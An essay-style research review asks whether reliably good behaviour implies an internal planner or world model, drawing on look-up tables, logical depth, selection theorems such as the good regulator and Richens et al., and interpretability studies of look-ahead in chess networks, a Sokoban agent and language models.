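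One can also object that a library of everything makes all knowledge of the past impossible. Bennett (2018), in *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend*, discusses a universe that reaches thermal equilibrium and then lasts for an immense time. Random motion will occasionally assemble something that appears to have a long history, such as a working brain with memories of events that never happened. To trust their evidence about the past, the inhabitants of such a universe have to assume, without support from observation, that they live unusually early in its history. Otherwise, he says, their science is no better than that of the people in Borges's story "The Library of Babel", whose shelves hold every possible 410-page book in random order. A critic who uses the library of tables to reject the inference from a good table to a past search would, by the same reasoning, have to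 reject the inference from a fossil to an animal.

### The wasp and its ancestors

The survivors' tables resemble animal instincts. A *Sphex* wasp drags a paralysed cricket to the entrance of its burrow, then goes in to inspect the nest before taking the cricket inside. In the usual telling, an experimenter can make the wasp repeat this routine many times by moving the cricket a few inches during each inspection.

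Someone raised this example in reply to Garrabrant. They said one could deny that the wasp is an agent, or treat it as part of a larger agent that did its searching long ago. That agent's "world model" would be the places where the wasp's ancestors lived, and its goal would be survival, whatever the wasp itself seems to want. They argued that defining the terms this loosely more or less guarantees the conjecture. A process can reliably achieve a particular outcome only if it has information about that outcome, and under these definitions anything that carries information about the world is a world model, and any process that yields information about outcomes is search.

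Garrabrant answered that he wanted his definition to include evolution, and he asked whether the argument could be made to feel more like a formal proof. But he suggested that there might be a spectrum, and that evolution alone might not get much further than *Sphex*. To produce more agent-like behaviour, evolution might first have to produce a mesa-optimiser, a system that does some searching of its own.

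This suggestion is more interesting than the guaranteed version of the conjecture, because it could turn out to be false. There is some reason to believe it. Evolution can shape a fixed response only if ancestors met a situation often enough for the response to affect how many of them survived. Evolution could not fill in most of the rows for Block's robot, because they are for histories that nobody will ever have. A planner with a good model of the world could work out an answer for a situation that had never occurred. But a table for the actual world doesn't need most of the robot's rows, and nobody has said how far along the spectrum such a table could get.

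Without the spectrum, Garrabrant has to choose between two unsatisfactory definitions of agent-like architecture. If it includes any process that keeps what works, the conjecture amounts to little more than the claim that good behaviour is rarely a coincidence. But if it requires a planner, the wasp is a counterexample for anyone who considers the wasp's behaviour agent-like.

### Information without a planner

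Everything that people make has planners in its causal history, because people plan, so the conjecture could be true for a bad reason. Suppose somebody draws up a 21-row table, rolls a die for each entry and happens to get a perfect table. That person planned to draw up the rows and fetch the die, but the planning contributed none of the 23 bits. The conjecture must therefore require that the planning explains why the entries are good.

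*GAZP vs. GLUT* implicitly meets this requirement for consciousness. Yudkowsky considers a chatbot that remixes what ordinary people have said about consciousness. He traces its remarks to the people who wrote the original text, not just to any conscious person who helped build the machine.

We could test for planning by asking whether the table would have been different if the goal had been different, but this would show only whether outcomes influenced the entries, not whether anything predicted those outcomes. If taking the last counter had meant losing, a planner filling in the table would have written different entries, whereas the die would have fallen the same way. But a Q-learner with the opposite reward would also have ended up with a different table, and so would a builder who tested random tables for the opposite result.

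The 23 bits could also have come from someone who knew the rule n mod 4 and did 21 divisions. Somebody must have discovered the rule, perhaps by working backwards through the game, as Ferguson does, or by noticing a pattern in the records of many games.

Someone who traces the table's improbability back to a planner needs a reason to stop there. If a person planned the entries, we can still ask where people got the ability to plan, and the answer is evolution. One comment on *GAZP vs. GLUT* makes this point about consciousness. It argues that luck produced the first living things and evolution later produced conscious ones, so a process can lead to a mind without having one at the start. The process needs only "an optimizer, or enough time for luck".

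### Could the table itself be evidence of long computation?

All of this assumes that we can learn something about a table's past. Bennett's measure of logical depth, which is roughly the amount of computation in an object's most plausible history, might let us do so from the table alone. The abstract of his 1988 paper on it, reprinted in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), gives the human body and the digits of π as examples of objects that "contain internal evidence of a nontrivial causal history".

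Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, defines depth by imagining a monkey that types random zeros and ones into a universal computer, which is one that can run any program. Let P(x) be the probability that the computer prints the string x and then stops. Let P_t(x) be the probability that it does so within t steps. The string x is t deep with b bits of confidence if

P_t(x) / P(x) < 2^(−b).

In words, fewer than one in 2^b of the monkey's successful attempts to produce x finish within t steps. Short programs count for more than long ones because the monkey is more likely to type them. If x is deep, any program that produces it quickly must be long, so the monkey is unlikely to type it.

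A random string is shallow because the monkey can do no better than type it out with an instruction to print it, and that program runs quickly. A million zeros are shallow because a short program can print them quickly. The second million digits of π may be deep, since the known short programs for them are slow, but nobody has proved that they are. Great age does not make an object deep. An old rock may contain evidence of when it solidified, but it is shallow if a computer could simulate its uneventful history quickly.

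A fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. Bennett calls this the slow-growth law. In his example, bacteria will not suddenly appear in a flask of sterile nutrient, but if somebody adds one bacterium, the flask will soon be full of them. The first bacterium was already deep, and copying it adds very little depth.

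Nobody appears to have applied logical depth to such look-up tables or to Garrabrant's conjecture, but Bennett's later post *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) contains two suggestive definitions. He calls an object "ambitious" if it makes a computer do a long computation that eventually stops. Such an object may be shallow, because it contains no evidence that anybody has ever done the computation. The code of a slow planner fits this description. He calls an object "wise" if it is deep and makes many other deep objects easy to compute. One of his examples is an efficient source of answers to a class of hard problems, and a large table of good moves might qualify. On this view, a table could contain evidence of past computation that the planner's code lacks.

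The counter-game table would look shallow even if somebody had filled it in by going through 489,395 complete games, because depth depends on the most concise explanation of an object and not on how it was actually made. The rule n mod 4 is short, and a computer can use it to generate a table for a million counters about as fast as it can print one.

The seven-piece chess tables are better candidates. A program that just printed the compressed files would have to contain about 1.5 × 10^14 bits. A program that used the rules of chess to carry out retrograde analysis would be millions of times shorter, but it would take months to run on large machines. Unless there is a short, fast method that nobody has found, the tables are deep, and luck is a very poor explanation for them. Such a method is hard to rule out. Bennett says that proving an object deep takes exponential effort, and that nobody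 can prove an object shallow. Even a proof of depth would support only a statistical conclusion about the past, since there are many ways to compute any object.

If we could establish that a table was deep, we would know that it probably resulted from a long computation or something equivalent, but not that anyone had planned. Fossils are deep because of evolution, and the digits of π, if they are deep, are deep because of arithmetic. A planner can also produce a shallow table, as in the counter game. Logical depth might therefore help support a version of the conjecture that counts evolution as search, but we can't use it to determine whether a planner was involved.

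### Situations the makers did not cover

Suppose we know that a planner who wanted to take the last counter filled in every row of a table correctly. We can then predict the entry for 17 without reading it. Chess players likewise rely on tablebase entries that nobody has looked at, because they know how a program computed them. A past search is good evidence about the situations it covered.

The table's past explains much less about what happens with a pile of 22 counters, for which the table has no row. A planner would take two and leave 20. In the discussion of *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, Harwood says that a table given an unlisted input might return nothing, give an error message or blow up, and he assumes that it will at least not return the correct answer. A commenter points out that the program might divide the input by the length of the table and use the remainder to choose a row.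 In the counter game, the program would then use the row for one counter when the pile has 22. It would take one and leave 21, from which a good opponent can win. With 25 counters, the same code would use the row for four and take one, which happens to be right. The skill of the people who filled in the rows has nothing to do with either result.

Knowing the makers' purpose could even mislead us, since someone who thinks of the table as trying to win might wrongly expect it to adapt if the rules changed so that taking the last counter loses. The wasp shows the same rigidity when an experimenter moves its cricket, a situation its ancestors rarely faced.

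This makes the historical reading less useful to the people most interested in the agent structure problem. Dovetail wants to infer from good performance how agentic a system is, because it regards agents as a more dangerous kind of AI. It adds that if the conjecture is false, some systems could perform reliably in many environments without being agents inside, and those would be safer. A table with a planner only in its past could be such a system. It would satisfy the historical reading but have none of the structure that Dovetail wants to detect.

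The search that produced a system matters more if it is still going on. A commenter on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* considers a computer that steers the world through a single security flaw. Its influence ends when somebody fixes the flaw, whereas an agent that could plan would look for another one. A pathogen that does not evolve has the same limitation, since immune systems adapt and people invent vaccines. If the pathogen does evolve, the search that produced it is continuing and may find a way round the vaccine. A table can also cope with new situations if its makers keep revising it, but then the system still includes a planner. Block lets his programmers revise their machine so that it can keep up with current events.

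## Do proofs that good performance requires a world model apply to tables?

According to several theorems, any policy that performs well enough must have a model of its world, whatever it is made of and wherever it came from. If these theorems apply to look-up tables, a successful table has at least one part of agent-like structure, even though it seems to be only a list of actions.

Wentworth calls results of this kind selection theorems. They prove that all systems in some class that pass a test of performance share a feature. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) describes them as conclusions about representation that follow from performance guarantees. Wentworth's version of the agent structure problem requires an ambitious selection theorem that covers both a world model and a search process. The theorems proved so far deal with the world model, and their definitions of "model"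 differ considerably.

### The good regulator

The oldest of these proofs comes from a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising its entropy. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest regulator that does this gives one definite response to each state.

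The proof works by showing that a regulator gains nothing by responding to the same state in different ways. If two responses to a state lead to different outcomes, always choosing the one whose outcome is already more common overall would make the outcomes less spread out. If they lead to the same outcome, the regulator needs only one of the responses.

The "model" is this mapping from states to responses, which is all a look-up table contains. In the counter game, let the outcome be the remainder when the pile left for the opponent is divided by four. The 21-row table always makes the remainder zero from the 16 winnable piles, so the outcome is perfectly predictable and the table counts as a model of the game. It reflects something about the game, since it gives the same action for 5, 9, 13 and 17. But nobody could use it to find out what would happen if a player took three from five.

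The mapping doesn't have to reflect even that much. A regulator that has to keep a lamp off can press the "off" button whatever state the lamp is in. Richens and Everitt (2024) say in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that "some imagination is needed" to get the usual lesson from the theorem, because the best regulator may be trivial in this way.

In 2021 Wentworth proposed a repair, in which the regulator has to keep information for a later choice among many tasks. To see the effect in the counter game, suppose a player looks at the pile, writes a note, and must then choose a move from the note alone. Under the usual rules three notes are enough, because the player can write down the winning move, and any note will do for a losing pile. Now suppose the player learns only after writing the note whether the most anyone may take is three or four. The note must then give the right move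 for both versions, which takes 12 different notes for piles of up to 21. If the limit could also be 21, the winning move would be to take the whole pile, so the note would have to record exactly how many counters there were.

The repaired theorem requires a regulator's memory to preserve every distinction the later tasks depend on, so a fixed response is not enough. Two tables can still satisfy it, one listing a note for each pile and the other listing a move for each combination of note and rule. Russell and Norvig's table-driven agent satisfies it even more easily, because it stores every percept it receives and so never discards a distinction.

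### Decisions that survive interference

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis, that does not affect the environment. Before the decision, someone may change the environment by fixing one of its variables, altering a variable according to a set rule, or choosing at random between such changes. The agent knows what was changed but has had no practice in the altered environment. Its regret, the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best possible, must be at most δ after every such change. The best decision must also depend on how the environment behaves, since otherwise one fixed decision would always suffice.

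For almost all problems of this kind, the agent's decisions are enough to reconstruct a causal Bayesian network covering every variable that influences the agent's utility. The network shows which variables directly influence which others, and includes the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The reconstruction is exact if the agent is optimal. For small δ, the errors grow in proportion to δ and some weak causal links may be missing. "Almost all" excludes finely balanced cases, such as a variable that makes the utility more erratic without changing its average.

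The proof looks for the points at which the best decision changes. Suppose an agent has to say whether a lawn is wet and scores a point for being right. Left alone, the lawn is wet one morning in five. If somebody soaks it with probability q, the chance that it is wet becomes

q + (1 − q)/5,

which reaches one half when q = 3/8. An optimal agent therefore answers "dry" when q is smaller and "wet" when it is larger. Anyone who finds that the answer changes at 3/8 can work back to the original one in five. Repeating the procedure with a sprinkler forced on, and again with it forced off, would show how much the sprinkler affects the lawn.

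A table's answers change at the same value of q. No finite table could have a row for every value of q, but one with a row for each hundredth would show the change between 0.37 and 0.38. That puts the lawn's ordinary chance of being wet between about 0.194 and 0.206. Richens and Everitt call such a policy "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model, and this is as true of the table as of an agent that reasons about sprinklers.

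### Agents that can pursue many goals

The best-known recent theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), is about agents that act repeatedly and accept different goals. It applies to environments with finitely many states, where the agent can always see the current state and every state is reachable from every other. There must be at least two actions, and the probabilities of moving between states must stay fixed.

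A goal can be a series of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such series. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest series. An agent qualifies if, for every goal of depth N or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.2, for example, it must succeed at least 80 per cent as often as an ideal agent. Here δ is a proportion, not an amount of utility as it was for the lawn.

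By a world model Richens and colleagues mean an estimate of every transition probability, which is the chance p that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. These estimates are all one needs to simulate the environment. The theorem says that an agent's policy determines an estimate p̂ of each one, with an error of at most

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((N − 1)(1 − δ))).

The error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the goals' depth, so the guarantee is about ten times as precise for goals a hundred times as deep. Even an agent that performs much worse than the ideal reveals an accurate model if it maintains that level of performance on deep enough goals.

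The procedure for extracting the estimates presents the agent with disguised bets. Take the vacuum cleaner that moves between squares A and B, ignore the dirt, and put a thick rug on B. Moving right from A works seven times in ten, and otherwise the wheels slip and the cleaner stays on A. Moving left from B always works. An examiner starts the cleaner on A, picks a number k from 0 to 10, and sets it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

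- open with Right, then make ten attempts to move from A to B, of which at most k succeed;
- open with Left, then make ten such attempts, of which more than k succeed.

The opening move doesn't count as an attempt. The cleaner has no control over how many attempts succeed, so it can only choose the likelier bet and then carry out the attempts, returning to A after each success. The chance of more than six successes is about 65 per cent, and of more than seven about 38 per cent. The best opening move is therefore Left for every k up to 6 and Right from 7 onwards.

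The examiner raises k until the opening changes, subtracts a half from that k, and divides by the number of attempts. With ten attempts the opening changes at k = 7, so the estimate is (7 − ½)/10 = 0.65, when the true probability is 0.7. With 100 attempts it changes at k = 70, and the estimate improves to 0.695. Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, since the opening is one sub-goal and each attempt adds two. At that depth the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.145 for a perfect agent. An agent with δ = 0.4 might also bet on more than seven successes. Its opening would then change at k = 8, and the estimate would be 0.75.

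### The same model from thirteen rows

The cleaner could also run on a look-up table with 13 rows. Eleven rows give the opening move for each value of k, which is Left from 0 to 6 and Right from 7 to 10. The other two give the later moves, which are Right from square A and Left from square B. No policy could do better on these eleven goals. The examiner asks only for opening moves, so the procedure gets 0.65 from the table, as before.

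The table's information about slipping lies in where the column of openings changes from Left to Right, though 0.7, the rug and the wheels don't appear in any row. A planner might store 0.7 and use it to work out which bet is more likely to win. The theorem applies to the planner, the table and any other policy that makes the same choices, because it shows that their policies carry the same information.

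Richens and colleagues say this themselves. Their theorem establishes that the policy encodes a world model but not that the agent uses the model for anything, such as planning. They define an agent as a map from histories and goals to actions, which is also a fair description of a table. (A table with a row for every history might run out of rows where a goal has no deadline and a move can fail many times in a row. But the theorem allows for some failures, so a long enough table would still qualify.)

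Other statements of the result are easier to misread. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper about language models that simulate environments for AI agents, cites the theorem as establishing world models "not merely as useful but as necessary for general-purpose agents". This is correct if it means that a general agent's policy must carry the information, but it does not follow that the agent must have a separate component that makes predictions. Richens and colleagues also write that a general agent must have "learned" a model, but the proof does not depend on how the agent acquired its policy, so it applies even to a table that was filled in at random and happens to perform well.

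The model recovered from a table may be that of the planner it was recorded from, and it may be wrong. If a planner wrongly believed that the wheels slipped half the time, its opening would change at five, and so would the opening of a table recorded from it. The procedure would return 0.45 for both. Richens and colleagues show that their theorem also holds for an agent that does well according to its own model rather than in the real environment. The procedure then recovers what the agent believes, which for the table would be what the planner had believed.

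Their experiments illustrate the same point. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, on between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about any of them. A simplified version of the procedure still worked well. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. These agents did plan, since each learned an explicit model and computed its actions from it. But the procedure didn't use that model, so it would have made the same errors on tables recorded from the agents.

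The theorem gives no useful result for agents that care only about the next step. A second theorem in the paper proves that no procedure can narrow down any transition probability from a policy that is perfect at such immediate goals. If the cleaner is on A and has to be on B a moment later, it moves right whether its wheels slip three times in ten or nine times in ten. Its choice reveals which action is better, but not how good either action is.

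### A table with only one goal

The counter-game table has only one goal, to take the last counter, so a theorem about agents that accept many goals doesn't cover it. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) ask how much one can learn about an environment from a policy that is optimal for a single goal. The policy chooses its action from the current state alone, and its goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time, where some states give more reward than others.

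They assume that, before seeing the policy, we regard every set of transition probabilities as equally likely. If the environment has n states and the agent has m actions, learning the optimal policy then provides exactly

n × log2(m)

bits of information about the environment.

The proof works by relabelling actions. There are m^n possible policies, since each of the n states can have any of m actions. If one policy is best in some environment, we can make any other policy best for the same reasons by swapping the effects of the two policies' actions wherever they differ. Every policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, so learning which policy is optimal reduces the number of possible environments by a factor of m^n.

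With two squares and two moves there are four possible policies, so knowing the policy gives us two bits of information. If the reward comes from being on B, we learn which move is better from A and which is better from B. For the environment with 20 states and five actions, the policy gives us about 46 bits. That environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so a policy for a single goal contains only a sketchy model of it.

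Storing the policy as a table with one action per state takes exactly the same number of bits. Because the starting probabilities are equal, every bit in an optimal table is a bit of information about the world. Harwood and colleagues call this information an implicit world model, and say their result does not specify what form an internal model must take.

### Adding assumptions about the inside

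A theorem needs a premise about structure to reach a conclusion about structure. Nayebi's premise is that a policy depends on its history only through a memory, M. The same history always produces the same memory, but several histories may produce the same one. This lets the theorem cover environments that the agent can only partly observe, which Richens and colleagues had left open. Nayebi also lets the policy act partly at random, and requires it to do well only on average over a set of tests, not on every one. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) is another extension to partly observed environments.

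Suppose a robot faces a closed door, having seen earlier whether somebody locked it. The door looks the same either way. A push has a 90 per cent chance of opening it if the robot saw it left unlocked, and a 10 per cent chance otherwise. The robot has to bet on whether a push will work. If its memory is the same in both cases, it must bet the same way in both, or at random with the same odds. When the two cases are equally common, it wins half its bets, whereas a robot that remembered would win 90 per cent. The relative shortfall is 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 44 per cent.

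Suppose that two histories are equally common and that the best bets after them are opposite, each with a winning chance of at least ½ + γ. An agent whose memory merges the two histories loses at least 2γ/(1 + 2γ) of the best possible success rate on those bets. An agent whose average shortfall is small enough therefore cannot merge many such pairs.

Simple bets like this show only which outcome is more likely. Nayebi estimates the probability by having the agent choose between betting on the outcome and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and varying that chance. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and a perfect agent, the typical error (root mean square) is at most 0.05.

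This conclusion is about the inside of the agent, and the table-driven agent satisfies it because it never merges two histories. A stricter condition allows the memory only the distinctions that the confident bets require. Nayebi proves that if two agents meet this condition and their shortfall shrinks to zero on the same tests, they must have the same memory states under different labels. If one agent plans from its memory and the other looks up an action for each memory state, the theorem still applies to both, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

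A limit on the table's length would be a different kind of premise. Richens and colleagues state their theorem for an agent that can handle every goal up to a certain depth. With 20 states and five actions, there are 100 state-action combinations, and any set of these can serve as a target. No one could build a table with a row for each of the resulting 1.3 × 10^30 or so targets, even before counting goals that combine targets in sequence.

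But the proof uses only a small family of goals, the bets about transitions. There are 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions. With ten attempts at each, a table needs eleven opening moves per transition, or 22,000 in total. Each set of eleven changes from one move to the other only once, so a shorter program could store just the point where it changes. That would leave a list of 2,000 numbers, each giving a transition probability to about the nearest tenth. A length limit that forced this abbreviation would turn information scattered through the table into a recognisable world model.

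The shorter program still wouldn't need to plan. It could choose its opening by comparing k with a stored number, then follow 380 stored directions for getting from each state to each of the others. One could call the first step a rudimentary comparison of outcomes, but the program has no procedure for working out how to pursue an unfamiliar goal, and it would fail at most of the 10^30 targets that the full theorem includes. A policy of modest length that succeeded at all of them would be a much better candidate for a planner, though none of these theorems proves that it would have to be one.

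Another possible premise is about how a system's choices change when somebody alters its internal parts. As in the reversed counter game, a planner needs only one change, while a table needs many. If a thicker rug made the wheels slip half the time, the planner would update one stored number, but the table for 100 attempts would need 20 new entries. If altering one internal part changes all of a system's choices in the way that a corresponding change in the world would require, then the choices depend on that part, and it is reasonable to say that the system uses it as a model.

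Richens and colleagues warn that an argument that an agent has a world model risks being circular if it assumes this behaviour, because an agent that adapts correctly to every such alteration is already very close to having a causal model. Researchers can avoid the circularity by opening up the system, changing the part and observing what the system does, instead of assuming how it behaves.

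## What has been found inside networks that act as if they plan?

Trained neural networks are natural systems to examine for internal planning. A network turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that control this arithmetic, until the outputs are good. Since nobody chooses the steps by hand, we don't know beforehand whether they amount to planning.

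A chess network is far too small to be a complete table. A well-known one from 2024 has 270 million parameters, or one for about every 1.6 million legal positions with seven pieces on the board. But it could still be a large collection of shortcuts, like the rule that takes n mod 4 counters, each of which works in some kinds of position and uses no lookahead.

### A network taught by a search engine

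In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained that network to imitate the evaluations of Stockfish 16, a chess program that searches ahead. They took 10 million games played by people on Lichess and ran Stockfish for 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position to estimate the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken about 24 years to compute one at a time. The network, a transformer like those behind language models, learned to predict the estimate from the position and the move.

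The network scores every legal move, and the program plays the one with the highest score without examining the opponent's replies. The program reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but it did less well against other programs.

| Player | Searches during play | Rating against programs | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 270-million-parameter network | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
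| Leela Chess Zero, move-choosing network alone | no | 2224 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero with search | yes | 2620 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per move | yes | 2713 | 99.8% |

The program played without search, with one exception. The network gives many winning moves the same top score, so it could switch between ways of winning and never finish the game. When its five best moves all scored above 99 per cent, the program checked with Stockfish and, if Stockfish confirmed the result, played Stockfish's move.

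"Amortized" here means that the builders did the planning in advance, as with a chess tablebase. One can think of the network as a compressed table built using search, which fits the historical reading well. But it can't be a plain list. Each estimate falls into one of 128 ranges, which takes seven bits to record, so the 15.3 billion answers would fill about 107 billion bits. At 32 bits per parameter, the network has fewer than 9 billion bits. A list would also have no answers for new positions, and only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions had occurred in training.

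Ruoss and colleagues conclude that memorisation cannot explain the results and that the network approximates Stockfish's search-based estimates, but this leaves open how it does so. They also compared smaller networks that had the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. The network with two layers solved 55 per cent of the puzzles, the one with four solved 41 per cent, and those with eight or more solved about 80 per cent. The extra layers could allow either more steps of look-ahead or more elaborate shortcuts, and going from 16 layers to 32 didn't help.

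Later work made such networks stronger. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team (2024) designed a transformer to play well rather than to imitate a search engine. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes a network that learned from the newer Stockfish 17 and was tested on positions unlike those in its training. But researchers have had to examine a network's internal states to find out whether it looks ahead.

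### Changing a prediction and watching the move

The counter game shows what to look for inside a network. Suppose the planner saves its results as labels, marking four counters as a "loss" for the player who faces them and five as a "win". If we swap these two labels, the planner facing six counters takes one instead of two, because five is now marked as a loss for its opponent. Its moves from seven and eight also change. Changing the look-up table's rows for four and five cannot affect its move from six.

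Finding a prediction inside a system does not show that the system uses it to choose actions. A look-up table for a game could have an extra column that records what will happen later, and a researcher could read predictions from that column even if it had no effect on the table's moves. To test whether a system uses a prediction, the researcher has to change the internal state that seems to represent a future event, keep the present situation the same, and see whether the present action changes to match.

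In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program. Leela normally combines a network with a search through future positions, but they examined the network alone as it chose a move in a single pass through its 15 layers. The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, which makes it easier to see where it holds information.

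The researchers wanted positions in which shortcuts were likely to fail, so they started with 900,000 puzzles and discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4 and gives checkmate. White should give up the knight only because the checkmate follows. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should influence its decision to move the knight to g6.

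To test this, the researchers made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They ran Leela on both versions, then ran it on the original again with its numbers for one square at one layer replaced by those from the altered version. When they did this in the tenth layer for the square where the follow-up move would land, the odds on the correct first move typically fell by a factor of about 6.6, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Replacing the numbers for the most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, typically reduced the odds by a factor of only 1.7.

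The network also has a link that carries information from the follow-up square back to the square of the first move. This link is one of about 1.5 million numbers that control how information passes between squares. Setting it to zero cut the odds on the right move by a factor of at least 4.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the other 4,095 links in the same component had a much smaller effect.

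Another experiment makes it less plausible that the network only represents h4 as a dangerous square. Some of Leela's components pass information along the lines on which a particular piece moves: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. Jenner and colleagues let the network represent the follow-up move but blocked the components for the piece making it from passing on what that piece could do once it had arrived. In 60 per cent of the puzzles tested, the odds on the best first move fell by a factor of at least 4.5. Blocking the components for other pieces had little effect. The choice of first move therefore depends on the consequences of a later move that has not yet been played.

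Finally, they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a network's inner states, to identify the follow-up square. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for probes trained on a copy of the network with random parameters.

This is good evidence that Leela looks ahead along one line of play in selected positions. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines, as a planner should, and they could not describe its whole procedure.

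### Look-ahead that the network overrules

Later studies of Leela found look-ahead that is less uniform than a planner's. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, traced some influence from moves as far ahead as the seventh turn, counting both players' turns, though the probes read these distant moves poorly. In 609 puzzles with an alternative line, disturbing the squares that mattered to one line often made the network choose the other, which suggests that it considers both. The components that carry look-ahead vary with the type of position. The link that Jenner and colleagues found matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the follow-up lands on a different square. In some other types of position, no single component of this kind has much effect.

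*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer Leela network processes different candidate moves through largely separate, parallel pathways. In one position, White can checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of 28.8 per cent and prefers a pawn capture, at 35.8 per cent. A planner that tried each move and checked for mate would never make this mistake, which Lin and colleagues trace to the network giving too much weight to defence.

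The network can also find the correct move and then discard it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off, for each layer, the move that the network studied by Jenner and colleagues would choose if it stopped there. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not at the end. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate.

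The network still looked ahead in these positions. Probes could read the follow-up move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for puzzles that the network solved, and cutting the link back from the follow-up square made the correct first move less likely. But most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the last layers favoured safer moves. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. The same kind of adjustment raised its score on a general set of puzzles from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, although it also made some correct answers wrong.

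A look-up table can act like a planner without planning, while the chess network Leela sometimes looks ahead correctly and then chooses a move without using the result. Someone who found Leela's look-ahead machinery and assumed it controlled every move would predict some of its moves wrongly.

### Plans in a network that learned by trial and error

Leela's network is trained to match the moves that a search through future positions examined most often, so perhaps it looks ahead only because it had a planner to copy. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had no planner to copy. It learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

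The network is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no explicit model of the game to plan with. It learned from 250 million steps of play. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. A planner in the counter game does much the same, but this definition doesn't require the predictions to come from a separate world model.

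They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". Each probe had only 160 parameters and was given the network's activity at a single square, so it had little capacity to compute the route itself. The probes did far better than similar ones given the board instead.

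Together, the answers form arrows that usually trace connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes change as the network continued to compute. In one level, the network started with a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and several parts developed at once. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes largely from examples like these.

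The researchers then altered the inner representation of the plan and could steer the agent into forming and carrying out a different one. The board had not changed, so a response stored for that board would not have changed either. This makes it hard to argue that the arrows have no effect on what the agent does.

The Sokoban result shows that a training process without a planner can produce one, but not that solving Sokoban requires one. A table recorded from the network would solve the same levels and contain no arrows to alter. The chess and Sokoban experiments are evidence about what training tends to produce in a network of limited size that is continually given new positions.

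### Choosing the rhyme first

Language models are a harder case because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and their basic training is to predict the next one. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, writes rhyming couplets. They broke its internal activity into features, which are patterns that each correspond to something recognisable, such as a particular word.

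Lindsey and colleagues found that features for possible rhyme words were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line of a rhyming couplet. When they suppressed those features and activated the ones for another word, the line ended differently. The same intervention at other points in the text had no effect. If the model chose a rhyme only when it reached the last word, the choice would not depend on the line break in this way.

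This shows that the model chose its rhyme early, but not necessarily that it built the line to reach that rhyme. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard, under which an inner representation must help cause both the planned word and the words that prepare for it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases. For example, they have features for "accountant" that cause them to write "an" instead of "a" before the word, and removing those features changes what they write. When writing couplets, models often identify a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

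Other models also differ in whether they use what they represent. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, studied three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, at more than ten sizes. In all three families, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme at the line boundary, and more clearly in larger models. But when Ma and Rui replaced the internal states there, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information, while the others held it without using it, like the table with an extra column.

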